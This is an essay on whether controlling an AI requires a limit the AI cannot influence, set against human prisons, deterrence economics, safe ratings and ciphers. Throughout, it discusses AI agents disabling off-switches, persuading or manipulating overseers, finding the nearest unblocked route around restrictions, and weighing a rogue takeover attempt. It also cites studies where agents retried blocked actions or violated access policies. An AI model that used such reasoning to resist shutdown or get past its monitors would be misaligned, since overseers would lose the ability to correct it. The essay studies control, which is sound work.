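# Do Human Institutions Show That Control Needs No One-Way Constraint?

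## The claim about one-way constraints and the objection from human institutions

A prisoner cannot open the cell door that a guard has locked, but still has some influence over the guard. The two see each other every day, and the prisoner can offer the guard money, fake an illness, strike up a friendship over several months, or throw a punch when the door opens.

People who write about the risks of advanced AI disagree about what to conclude from such cases. Some hold that humans can reliably control an AI only through a limit that affects the AI but that the AI cannot affect. An AI that exchanges messages with the people who maintain its machines is in much the same position as the prisoner, so on this view reliable control of it looks impossible. Sceptics answer that control needs no such limit, because states, armies and employers have long controlled people who could affect their controllers.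 Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "needs".

### Agents inside and outside their world

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from research on what it means for a system to pursue goals. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the main idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can rewire Alexei's brain. Emmy is a robot with no screen or controller, because it is part of the world it is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an agent like Emmy: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and its parts are similar to the parts of everything around it.

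Their survey is about Emmy's trouble in reasoning well, with little on how anyone might restrain Emmy. The last of the four marks matters most for control. If the agent, the lock and the guard are all made of the same sort of stuff, the agent can in principle change the other two. An *embedded agent* is an agent that is part of the same physical world as its limits and its enforcers, and so can in principle affect them. An *enforcer* is any person, group or device that detects, stops or punishes a breach, such as a guard, a tax inspector or a program that scans an AI's outputs.

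A *one-way constraint* is a limit that acts on an agent while the agent cannot act on the limit or on whoever maintains it. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an example of the difference this makes. MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, almost certainly does not know that humans could shut it down, and it cannot prevent them from doing so. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what the humans want. Thornley then imagines a more powerful agent, "Robot", that knows about its off-switch and can perhaps disable it. Whether Robot shuts down depends on what the humans want and also on what Robot wants.

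Thornley makes the distinction exact with three probabilities. The agent expects the shutdown button to be pressed with probability *g* if it leaves the button alone, *f* if it tries to prevent the pressing, and *h* if it tries to cause it. For an agent like Robot, *f* < *g* < *h*. Under a one-way constraint, all three are equal because nothing the agent does changes the chance of shutdown. But these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly thinks it cannot affect the button will behave like MuZero until it learns better. An observer who sees only the good behaviour cannot tell whether a real one-way constraint or ignorance produced it.

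*Circumvention* means getting past a constraint by any route, including evading it, disabling it, corrupting it, or winning over the people who enforce it. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover both a prisoner who picks the lock and one who persuades the guard to open the door.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument that the sceptics attack is short:

1. Reliable control of an agent requires a one-way constraint on that agent.
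2. An embedded agent can affect anything that affects it.
3. Therefore nobody can reliably control an embedded agent.

If an embedded agent can affect whatever affects it, then no constraint on it is one-way. If reliable control also requires a one-way constraint, then such an agent cannot be reliably controlled. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these two premises.

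The premise that control requires a one-way constraint has a serious version in computer security. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a design guide from the US standards agency NIST, sets four criteria for any mechanism that enforces a limit in a computer system. The mechanism must be impossible to bypass, be impossible to tamper with, operate on every occasion, and be small and simple enough for engineers to assess. The guide quotes an older report by James P. Anderson, which calls the tamper-proofing requirement obvious, since a check on access is worthless if an attacker can alter the mechanism that performs it. But the guide also accepts that designers often cannot eliminate a vulnerability, and tells them in that case to reduce the potential for loss "to an acceptable level" within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. Engineers therefore work with both a strict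 requirement and a looser one, which correspond to different senses in which a one-way constraint might be necessary.

The claim that an embedded agent can affect anything that affects it has a precedent in physics. Brown and Lehmkuhl (2013), in *Einstein, the reality of space, and the action–reaction principle*, trace the idea that whatever acts on other things can also be acted on by them. Einstein wrote in 1922 that scientific thinking has no place for a thing "which acts itself, but which cannot be acted upon". Brown and Lehmkuhl are more cautious, pointing out that the principle is not logically necessary and may have an exception. In the standard pilot-wave version of quantum mechanics, the wavefunction guides the particles but is not affected by them.

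Exotic exceptions of that sort matter little to a prison or a data centre. The word "affect" is a bigger problem. A prisoner who leans on a wall pushes it without bringing it down. Physics at most guarantees some effect in each direction, but to break out, an agent needs an effect it can use to weaken the limit. Defenders of the argument believe that a sufficiently capable agent will find one, most likely through the people who maintain the limit. They may well be right, but that is a claim about capability, and it does not follow merely from the agent being embedded.

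### The objection

The sceptics test the argument's conclusion on people. The forum essay *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out that humans are also embedded agents. One of its examples of embeddedness is an agent that accidentally changes its own mind by dropping a rock on its head, which can happen to a person. Yet humans live under the control of other humans. On forums where AI-safety arguments circulate, sceptics often object in a single line that geniuses pay taxes and obey laws that merely competent people make and enforce.

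The objection adds two claims to the argument, that humans are embedded agents and that institutions reliably control them. If both are true, the argument's conclusion that nobody can reliably control an embedded agent is false, so at least one of its two premises is false. The case of the prisoner and the guard makes it hard to deny that embedded agents can affect their enforcers, so the sceptics reject the other premise, that reliable control requires a one-way constraint.

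The line about geniuses is weaker evidence than it looks. A brilliant physicist who pays taxes has usually not seriously tried to evade them, perhaps because the physicist thinks they are fair or has better things to do. Such a case shows that clever people comply, but not what would happen if they put their whole ability into not complying. Prisons are a harder test, because many inmates want to get out and have years to think about it.

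The objection also does not show that human institutions contain nothing like a one-way constraint. An inmate can befriend the guard on the landing much more easily than the armed officer in a post outside the wall. A defender of the argument could say that the post outside is mainly what keeps inmates in, and that prisons hold people to the extent that they approach a one-way constraint. Whether that is true depends on how prisons operate, so the fact that prisons exist does not settle it.

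### Three readings of "necessary"

If institutions control people who can reach their enforcers, as the sceptics say, how much this refutes the claim depends on what the one-way constraint is supposed to be necessary for. It could be necessary for guaranteed control, which never fails. It could be necessary even for control that is good enough in practice, where some attempts to evade control succeed but the losses are tolerable. Or it could be necessary only where there is a large *capability gap*, meaning that the agent far exceeds its enforcers in planning, speed, knowledge, persuasion or force.

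Some writers on AI clearly have guarantees in mind. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks his case into premises. One is that guaranteeing safety would amount to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Another is that existential risks allow no second chance, whereas people can recover from ordinary cybersecurity failures. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) also addresses guarantees, proving that no algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI can meet three conditions at once: it never passes an unsafe system, never fails a safe one, and runs in a feasible amount of computing time. Part of the proof rests on Rice's theorem, the result that no program can decide, for every other program, whether that program has a given non-trivial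 behaviour.

Human institutions are not a counterexample to claims about guarantees, because no prison or tax office has ever offered one. A single escape shows that a prison has no such guarantee. But these claims also support the argument less than they might seem to. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem concerns certification, and a system can be safe without a certificate. The theorem also allows a checker that rejects many safe systems so that it never passes an unsafe one. And if "reliable" means "guaranteed", the conclusion that nobody can reliably control an embedded agent also applies to every shoplifter and army recruit, and people have managed tolerably well without that guarantee.

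The objection is strong when control only has to be good enough in practice. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They note that a political party or a school teacher can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions assume. They also treat control as a matter of degree, and as something a person can have at one level and lose at another. If one inmate escapes in ten years, the prison governor has lost control of that inmate but still controls the prison. Most people would call that reliable control. If they are right, a limit that prisoners can sometimes get past is enough, and the premise that control requires a one-way constraint is false.

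Some legal scholars apply the same reasoning to machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that the law should act on AI agents directly, for instance by confiscating their funds. It argues that if the law responds to harmful behaviour with a sanction that on balance impedes the AI's goal, "competent agents will refrain". But a more competent agent is better both at recognising that a sanction would hurt it and at preventing the sanction. Which effect is larger depends on how capable the agent is relative to its enforcers.

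On the remaining reading, which concerns that comparison, a one-way constraint becomes necessary once the capability gap is large. Prisoners and guards belong to the same species, with similar lifespans and needs for food and sleep. The cleverest inmate is not nearly as far ahead of the prison staff as people imagine a superintelligence would be ahead of its overseers. Demski and Garrabrant describe that larger gap in a passage about an agent that designs a smarter successor. In one sense the designer has all the power, because it decides what to build, but in another sense the successor has all of it, because it is so much more intelligent.

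Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Rost's test case is a superintelligence with some public authority, so the AI does the governing. The paper still bears on control, because Rost examines whether the public could monitor such an authority, correct it and take its powers back, as legislatures can with central banks. Rost finds structural failures on four of six dimensions. The most telling result is that checks that work separately when the cognitive gap is modest begin to fail together when it is very large, because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight. If three independent checks each miss one breach in ten, only one breach in a thousand gets past all three, but an agent that can defeat the understanding on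 which they all rely gets past them at once. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) argues similarly that the legal tools of licensing, liability and sanctions "presume enforceability", and so depend on the state's ability to compel.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes that a large gap changes the answer. It contends that institutional chokepoints, such as rules that require several people to authorise an action, hold back a superintelligent agent more than an ordinary one, because an efficient agent wastes little time and a compulsory delay therefore slows it proportionately more. On this account, even an AI that had manipulated people into granting it control would face institutional and technical barriers before the transfer took effect. The paper concedes an exception for purely digital settings with no independent physical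 gate, where an agent can move money or reconfigure cloud servers before anyone reacts. This exception is large because AI agents do so much in those settings.

The examples from human institutions therefore refute, at most, the claim that control needs a one-way constraint to be good enough in practice. They do not refute the claim about guarantees. Ordinary prisons and tax offices cannot settle the claim about large capability gaps, because the people on both sides are too similar in ability.

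### Four positions

Writers take four broad positions on control across large capability gaps. Some maintain that controlling a highly capable agent requires a one-way constraint, because an agent that can affect the limits placed on it will eventually find a way past them. Others hold that enforcers need only ensure that the agent would lose more than it gained by circumventing its limits. A third group favors mutual enforcement, in which every enforcer is accountable to other enforcers. A fourth argues that human institutions work because the parties are roughly equal in ability, and that their success is little evidence about how to control an agent far more capable than its enforcers.

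## The case that control needs a one-way constraint

Defenders of the one-way constraint accept that prisons hold most of their inmates, but they doubt that the same methods would hold an agent that plans much better than its guards, makes far more escape attempts, and could do irreversible damage.

### Searching for a way round

An embedded agent can reason about guards, cameras and locks. If one of them blocks the agent's goal, getting past it becomes a step in the plan. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, argues that this tendency comes with the ability that makes agents useful. Surprises keep coming up in a long project, and an agent must return to the same target after each one to finish. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which describes what the agent does without making claims about what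 goes on inside it. An agent with a general skill at removing obstacles may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Developers are trying to build that skill. *AgentHeal* (Tan, 2026) tests whether web agents can find another legitimate source when a barrier blocks the first one. Average task success fell from 89.4% without barriers to 43.7% with them, so the skill is still unreliable. Some agents violated access policies in the process, which Tan counts as a fault.

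An agent blocked from one route to its goal will often take the closest one still open. This is called the "nearest unblocked" problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. As the AI becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. Its programmers penalise this, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts planning research into a new one. When they rule out AIs forcibly giving anyone psychoactive drugs, it considers paying humans to do it, and later an advertising campaign for heroin. After some of the patches, the AI goes back to harmless tasks, such as helping landladies take out the garbage, and the programmers see nothing wrong until it becomes clever enough to think of the next route.

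Those penalties are part of the AI's own goals, whereas a wall or a software permission lies outside them. The same reasoning carries over because it depends on how the agent searches. It holds only if the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some similar way, and the domain has too many alternatives for designers to check them all. In tic-tac-toe, designers can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose as the centre, but they can't check every alternative in a city or a computer network.

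Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, give some idea of how often another route exists. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under increasingly strict security rules. The strictest rules broke the benchmark's own solution to 39 tasks, but for 32 of those the researchers wrote a different solution that obeyed the rules. The other seven had no permitted solution because they required something the rules forbade. These were legitimate solutions to ordinary tasks, so the figures are weak evidence about escapes. They do suggest that closing the standard route usually leaves another, and that a limit can sometimes make a goal impossible to reach.

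Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Arbital that a design that maximises something and then patches the bad results looks doomed anyway, so reasonable people will mostly work on other designs. His reply addresses the happiness example better than the general worry, since other designs may also search widely.

Agents do not always treat a limit as an obstacle to get around, either. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. The login worked, so the agents could have carried on despite the notice. Some Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more weight. Their own disposition to respect the notice held them back, though in a task where little was at stake.

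The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, calls this "motivation control" and contrasts it with "option control", which limits what an agent is able to do. Societies use both: they make crime difficult, and they teach children that it is wrong. Carlsmith grants that an AI able to take over the world easily, by many different paths, could probably find one that its inhibitions did not cover. But much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an AI in that position. Without that assumption, we have to consider which routes the agent has and what it thinks of them. The search argument shows that a list of forbidden routes is probably incomplete, but it doesn't show that a given agent can find and use the gaps.

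### Many attempts at a small chance

Suppose a limit stops almost every attempt. It still has a *residual failure rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Call this rate *q* and the number of attempts *n*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

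If *q* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 1,000 attempts, 63% after 10,000, and over 99.99% after 100,000. To keep the total risk to 1% over 10,000 attempts, the limit would need a failure rate of about 1 in a million.

Prisoners rarely get close to 1,000 escape attempts. A failed escape brings heavy penalties, which is the point of the deterrence condition, and shows the guards where the weakness was. Software can try again in seconds, and may face no penalty if nobody notices the failed attempt.

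The formula assumes that *q* stays the same. If the guards learn from each failure and *q* falls by 1% each time, the total risk never exceeds 1%, however long the agent keeps trying. If the agent learns faster than the guards, *q* rises and the formula understates the danger. The arithmetic therefore shows that a limit with a fixed failure rate will almost certainly fail given enough attempts, but not that every costly limit eventually will.

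Identical copies of an AI break the independence assumption. If 10,000 copies each make one attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and usually only one or two do. If the copies all do the same thing in the same circumstances, they succeed or fail together. The chance of any success drops to 1 in 10,000, but a success now means 10,000 breaches at once. The average number of breaches is one in both cases. The enforcers are worst off when the copies try different things and share whatever works. They then face a 63% chance that some copy finds a route, and every other copy in a similar position can use it until they close it.

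Copies of current models tend to fail together. In the forecasting experiments of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models. Ten agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forecasting questions are very different from locks, so these numbers cannot be used directly in the formula. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a closer parallel, in which one adversarial prompt triggers the same failure in every agent built on a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single vulnerability could cause failures in all of them.

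Enforcers can share blind spots too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that software security works because the developer, the reviewer and the tester are unlikely to miss the same flaw. If one model does all three jobs, it can introduce a flaw, overlook it in review and never test for it. Using a different model as the monitor should help, though perhaps less over time. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

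### Failures that nobody can repair

A tax office that caught all but one evader in 10,000 would be doing superbly. The successful evader keeps some money, and the legislature can close the loophole once officials work out the trick. If each failure to catch an evader costs an amount *c*, then *n* attempts cost *nqc* on average, and a government can plan for that. It cannot plan this way for a failure that removes its ability to respond. If one success lets an agent disable its enforcers for good, the important quantity is the chance of at least one success, which climbs towards certainty in the formula above.

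Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that controlling a superintelligence (the "ASI" of the title) is a problem of this kind. One of the essay's examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which nobody could visit on Mars but which could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to look after the lander's ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. Engineers could repair many faults by radio, but they couldn't repair this one because the lander could no longer receive updates.

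An off-switch has the same weakness, since it protects people from an AI's mistakes only while it works. Unlike a battery update, an AI that can reach the switch may have a reason to disable it. The means of recovery therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, which is why irreversibility supports the case for a one-way constraint in particular rather than for caution in general.

Yudkowsky argues that learning from weaker AIs first is not enough, because any experiment people can survive differs in that very respect from the case that matters. Someone who handles ten dollars honestly may still steal a billion. Tests can miss important problems even when there is no adversary. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into its feed lines during an 11-month flight that no test on Earth had reproduced.

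Yudkowsky also points to the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built before the Second World War. France could lose any number of skirmishes and carry on, but it got no second try after the German army came through the Ardennes in 1940. It regained its territory four years later, but only with the help of allies that Germany had failed to conquer. The example therefore fits the argument about reach even better than the argument about single chances.

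One commenter on the essay replied that the real disagreement is about how much experiments on weaker systems reveal about stronger ones. That seems right, and we cannot work out the answer from space probes. There may also be warnings, since a failed takeover attempt would alert people. A participant in the discussion around *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* grants that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more capable AIs to come later. But the same participant thinks that an AI confident of winning would still be a significantly new situation.

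### A program between the model and its actions

Engineers already put something like a one-way constraint around many AI agents. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the design. A separate program, the runtime, surrounds a language model. Engineers write the runtime, and the model's training does not shape it. The runtime gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with text that names an action, such as running a search. The runtime checks the request against its permissions, then carries it out or refuses. It passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the runtime's stopping rule ends it. The paper calls the boundary between model and runtime the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body, but the term refers only to a division between parts of a software system.

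In an agent like this, the model can request that a file be deleted, but only the runtime can delete it. In this respect the agent resembles Alexei, the video-game player whom Demski and Garrabrant contrast with an embedded agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a stricter design, in which two checkpoints that use no machine learning enforce the agent's limits, which change only with explicit approval.

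The security rules that Davidovich and colleagues used are a practical example of this. All network traffic went through a proxy that the agent could not reconfigure. The agent could write to only a small part of the filesystem and could not regain administrator privileges, and every program it started had the same restrictions. Nobody told the agents about the rules, so a blocked action looked like an ordinary error. Some agents retried, some looked for another way to finish the task, and some gave up. If the mechanisms work as designed, nothing the agent does affects whether they hold, which is what a one-way constraint requires. However, the study measured success and cost on ordinary tasks, and a determined attempt to break out would be a harder test.

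The cut also separates the model from the runtime less completely than it seems to. A model that can run code is acting on a real computer, and a flaw in the software that confines it may let it reach the runtime. It may also do so by influencing people. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that control can leak through recommendations, because a system that cannot act may still influence what its users believe and do. Explicit approval has the same problem, since the agent may be able to persuade whoever gives it.

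Training can also weaken the cut. As developers train agents on the results of long sequences of actions, the models learn when to stop, which tool to use and how to recover from errors, all of which the runtime used to determine. They may also learn to exploit gaps in the runtime's checks. The paper concludes that limits at the interface remain valuable but "cannot substitute for model-level alignment", so the model itself must have adopted the intended goals. Defenders of the one-way constraint can agree that such limits are worth keeping. The call for alignment fits their view less well, because it means relying partly on the agent's motives, which are not the kind of constraint they say control requires.

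### How much separation is enough

Even the best runtime has engineers who maintain it and users who read its output, so no useful AI system meets the strict standard. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that no entity can have "absolute control", because nobody can guarantee that a control system is perfectly designed or will run without failures. Defenders of the one-way constraint therefore have to say how much separation would be enough.

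Their best answer is to judge a limit by how its failure rate changes as the agent becomes more capable. Charm may get a prisoner past a guard, but it won't get him through a solid wall. A limit is close enough to one-way if a much more capable agent would have hardly any better chance of getting past it. That chance must also be small enough, over all the attempts by all the copies, for people to accept when they could not repair the damage. This turns a yes-or-no requirement into a matter of degree, which is a real concession to the sceptics. But it still excludes many of the obstacles on which human institutions rely, because agents who are better at persuasion, bribery and planning are more likely to get past them.

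Some designs come closer to the standard than others. Arbital recommends listing the actions an AI may take instead of those it may not, so that actions nobody thought of stay forbidden. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proposes checking actions against formal mathematical constraints, so that the defender does not have to outwit a superintelligence. The method suits well-defined operations better than open-ended ones. It also has a serious gap, which the paper identifies. If the designers leave out a critical constraint, an agent can exploit the omission while remaining "mathematically compliant". The nearest unblocked strategy problem then returns, because a more capable agent is better at finding omissions in the specification.

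It is also hard to measure whether a design meets the standard. Designers can estimate a failure rate for the agents they have tested, but the standard depends on how that rate would change for more capable agents.

Separation also has drawbacks, though they may be tolerable. Under the strictest rules in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and average costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Many organisations would accept that to protect something important. It is much harder to separate an AI from the people who use its work. Designers can restrict an agent to writing reports, but someone has to read them, and a more capable agent can write more persuasive ones. Defenders may therefore meet their own standard for files and network connections well before they meet it for human readers. Until they meet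 it for readers too, they would have to limit what any one reader can do on the AI's advice.

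## The case that making circumvention costly is enough

Sceptics of the one-way constraint question why an agent would keep trying to get past a limit, as defenders suppose when they ask how long the limit would last. Plenty of employees could steal from their employers, and some would get away with it, but for most of them it would not be worth the risk. If enforcers can make circumvention too risky to be worthwhile, they can control an agent without putting the limit, or themselves, beyond its reach.

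### When an attempt is worth making

The best-known version of this idea comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, criminals need not have unusual motives, because different costs and benefits are enough to explain what they do. The theory predicts fewer offences when conviction is more likely, punishment is harsher, or lawful work pays better.

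In Becker's formula, a convicted offender pays a penalty but keeps the gain. FindLaw sets out a variant in which he keeps it only if he escapes conviction. The condition below follows that variant and adds a cost for making the attempt.

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of getting past a limit. If it succeeds, it gains *G* compared with complying. If it fails, the enforcers apply a *sanction*, a loss that leaves it worse off than complying by *L*. The attempt also costs *c* in time, tools or effort, whatever the outcome. On average, then, an attempt is worth

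*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*.

Complying is worth zero on this scale, because *G* and *L* measure differences from it. The agent therefore does better to comply when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*L* > *pG*.

This is the *deterrence condition*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *c* + *L* > *p*(*G* + *L*), so the condition holds whenever *p* is below the threshold

*p*\* = (*c* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose an employee could divert $100,000 from her company's accounts. If the company catches her, she loses her job and faces penalties, a combined loss equivalent to $200,000. Preparing the theft costs her $5,000 whether or not it succeeds. She can expect to come out ahead only if her chance of success is above 205,000 / 300,000, or about 0.68. With a 30% chance, she can expect to gain $30,000 and lose $145,000, so the theft does not tempt her. With a 70% chance, she can expect to gain $70,000 and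 lose $65,000, which leaves her $5,000 ahead on average.

The company can deter theft even if an attempt would probably succeed. With a 60% chance of success, she would still lose $25,000 on average by trying.

Enforcers can, for example, double her loss to $400,000, which raises the threshold to 0.81. Better pay also raises it if she would have to leave her job even after a successful theft. A rise worth $20,000 to her would then cut her net gain to $80,000 and increase her loss to $220,000, putting the threshold at 0.75. But no penalty will deter an agent that is certain to succeed if the prize is worth more than the attempt costs, because the agent would never incur the penalty. Those who think institutions work only among rough equals expect very capable agents to be in that position.

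Deterrence also reduces the number of attempts to get around a limit, whereas a better lock reduces the share that succeed. The number matters because a limit that fails 30% of the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. The employee has good reason not to make even one attempt, and if she tries and fails, she loses the job that gave her access to the accounts.

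Deterrence works badly on an agent that loses nothing by failing. When *L* is zero, the threshold is *c* / *G*. If each attempt at the $100,000 costs $5, any chance better than 1 in 20,000 is worth taking, so even a lock that stops all but one attempt in 10,000 would not deter the agent. Software whose failed attempts go unnoticed is close to this case.

Becker asks how many offences a society should permit. A government that cared only about deterrence could push the chance of conviction close to certainty and set every punishment above the criminal's gain, but beyond some point police, courts and prisons cost more than the harm they prevent. The essay reproduces American figures for 1965, in which crimes cost about $15 billion and governments spent a little over $4 billion on police, courts and corrections. Tolerating some crime makes sense when each offence does limited harm, but the same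 reasoning favours much heavier spending and far fewer breaches when one breach could do irreparable harm, as in Yudkowsky's examples.

The reasoning also implies that if offenders care only about average outcomes, a government can save money on police by halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment, without weakening deterrence. The cheapest policy is then a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. Becker suggests that such savings help to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders. This policy would be a poor way to control a dangerous agent, because if the threat fails to deter it, almost every attempt succeeds.

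### Locks rated by effort

Designers of locks and ciphers also consider what it takes to defeat them. *Computer Security in the Real World*, a conference talk, describes security outside computers as a matter of "value, locks, and police". Locks should be good enough to prevent too many break-ins, and police good enough to make burglary unprofitable. This matches the deterrence condition fairly closely. The value of what is inside determines *G*, better locks raise *c* and lower *p*, and police are meant to make burglars expect *L*.

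The US government rates its safes by how long they resist a break-in. The General Services Administration's purchasing guide for containers that hold classified documents (GSA, 2026) lists a Class 5 container as resisting forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry, which is stealthier still, for 20 man-hours. A man-minute is one minute of one person's work. Ten minutes is not long, so the rating is useful only if someone is likely to notice the attack and respond.

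Class 6 containers have no forced-entry requirement, though GSA approves them for top secret documents. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* explains that Class 6 containers typically hold documents, maps and plans, while Class 5 containers, which must resist forced entry for ten minutes, typically hold weapons, money and jewels. The likely reason is that a burglar who forces open a drawer of plans leaves damage, so the owner knows the plans have leaked and can change them, but knowing about the theft helps the owner of a stolen rifle much less.

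A rating of this kind always measures resistance to a particular attacker. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three test levels for gun safes. At the lowest, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools. At the next, two technicians attack it for ten minutes with carbide drills and pressure devices. The top level also lasts ten minutes, but with the most advanced tools, and a hole of more than two square inches counts as a failure. A safe that passes the lowest test may not last five minutes against the tools used in the highest.

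In computer security, the *work factor* of a mechanism is the effort needed to defeat it. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. Someone typing one every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, which may be enough to protect a staff noticeboard, but a computer testing a million a second would finish in less than half a second.

Ciphers can have far higher work factors. Lecture slides on Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) distinguish computational security from unconditional security. A computationally secure cipher could in theory be broken, but only with an infeasible amount of computing, whereas no amount would break an unconditionally secure cipher such as the one-time pad. In a one-time pad, the two sides share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Such keys are hard to distribute, so most communication relies on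 computational security. A modern cipher might use a 128-bit key, and a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10 billion billion years to try every possible key.

Making circumvention that hard is, for practical purposes, as good as imposing a one-way constraint. An attacker a thousand times faster would still fail to find the right key by trial and error, so this difficulty also meets the standard that defenders of the one-way constraint fell back on, and the two camps disagree less here than they seem to.

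A sensible attacker will steal the key, bribe someone who has it or look for a mistake in the software, because these are easier than trying every key. Nobody can reliably calculate how long it will take someone to find a mistake, so a lock can be much easier to defeat than its rating indicates. Ten minutes of resistance to drilling does not protect a safe from somebody who can work out the code. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, relays a report on two researchers who found two ways into safes with Securam Prologic electronic locks. The more widespread and dangerous way exploits a feature that lets locksmiths open safes legitimately and, according to one of the researchers, requires no specialised hardware.

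In the deterrence condition, *c* and *p* have to be the values for the best route the agent can find, but enforcers know only about the routes they have thought to test. This is the "nearest unblocked" problem again. The sceptics have an advantage over the defenders, though, because they can tolerate a few unblocked routes as long as the agent should still expect to lose by using them.

### Motives as well as penalties

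Carlsmith uses a similar comparison to ask when it would be rational for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways that its developers did not intend. The AI compares its best rogue option with its best non-rogue option. The rogue option may succeed or fail, and the AI has some estimate of the odds. If it succeeds, the AI receives a *pay-out*, which is the power it ends up with and the circumstances in which it has to use that power. To get there it has to follow a *path*, which may include lying or breaking into computers. Besides the odds, four things about the AI's motives affect the choice:

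- *Satisfaction* is how good the best non-rogue option is from the AI's point of view.
- *Ambition* is how much the AI values the pay-out.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the path.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is also an employee who might steal, but she has more to weigh. She could hack into her company's payment system and take about $10 million, and she thinks her odds of getting away with it are roughly even. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. If the theft succeeds, she will have to move abroad and live under another identity, so her ambition is how much she wants $10 million on those terms. She would also have to lie and steal, which she may not want to do. Failure would be fairly harmless if she couldn't get into the system and nobody noticed, but much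 worse if she were caught.

If she cared only about money, an even chance of gaining almost $10 million would attract her unless she stood to lose as much. Few employees have that much to lose. But money she can spend only in hiding is worth less to her, and she may be fond of her present life or hate the idea of deceiving her colleagues. These considerations make it easier to see why she might refuse.

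Inhibition has an advantage over punishment because the employee pays a penalty only if the company catches her, but she has to lie either way. In the deterrence condition, inhibition therefore behaves roughly like an increase in *c*. Suppose the first employee, who could take $100,000, dislikes lying so much that she would want another $30,000 to make up for it. Her threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.78, so a 70% chance of success is no longer high enough. To get the same result from punishment alone, the company would have to raise her loss from $200,000 to about $338,000. Inhibition's advantage grows as her chance of success rises. At 95%, a $200,000 penalty costs her only $10,000 on average, while her dislike of lying is still equivalent to a $30,000 loss.

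In this framework, developers can use option control to make a rogue plan less likely to work or the non-rogue option more attractive, and motivation control to strengthen the AI's inhibitions or reduce its ambition. Carlsmith thinks that writers on alignment concentrate too much on two extremes, in which developers try either to build an AI they could trust with any options and any amount of power, or to stay safe even if the AI's motives are as bad as possible. The demand for a one-way constraint belongs at the second extreme.

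Carlsmith argues that much of the "alignment" in everyday life comes from a mixture of limited options and decent motives. We don't require other people to be trustworthy with unlimited power, and few would be. We also don't make wrongdoing impossible. According to the book chapter *Security Systems*, for example, moral prohibitions against stealing keep most people from taking hotel towels, and security measures fill the gaps that moral, reputational and institutional pressures leave. A hotel that relied only on locks and penalties would need a lot more of both.

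For the same reason, Carlsmith objects to asking only whether an AI "can" take power. You could perhaps rob the local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether you would want to try.

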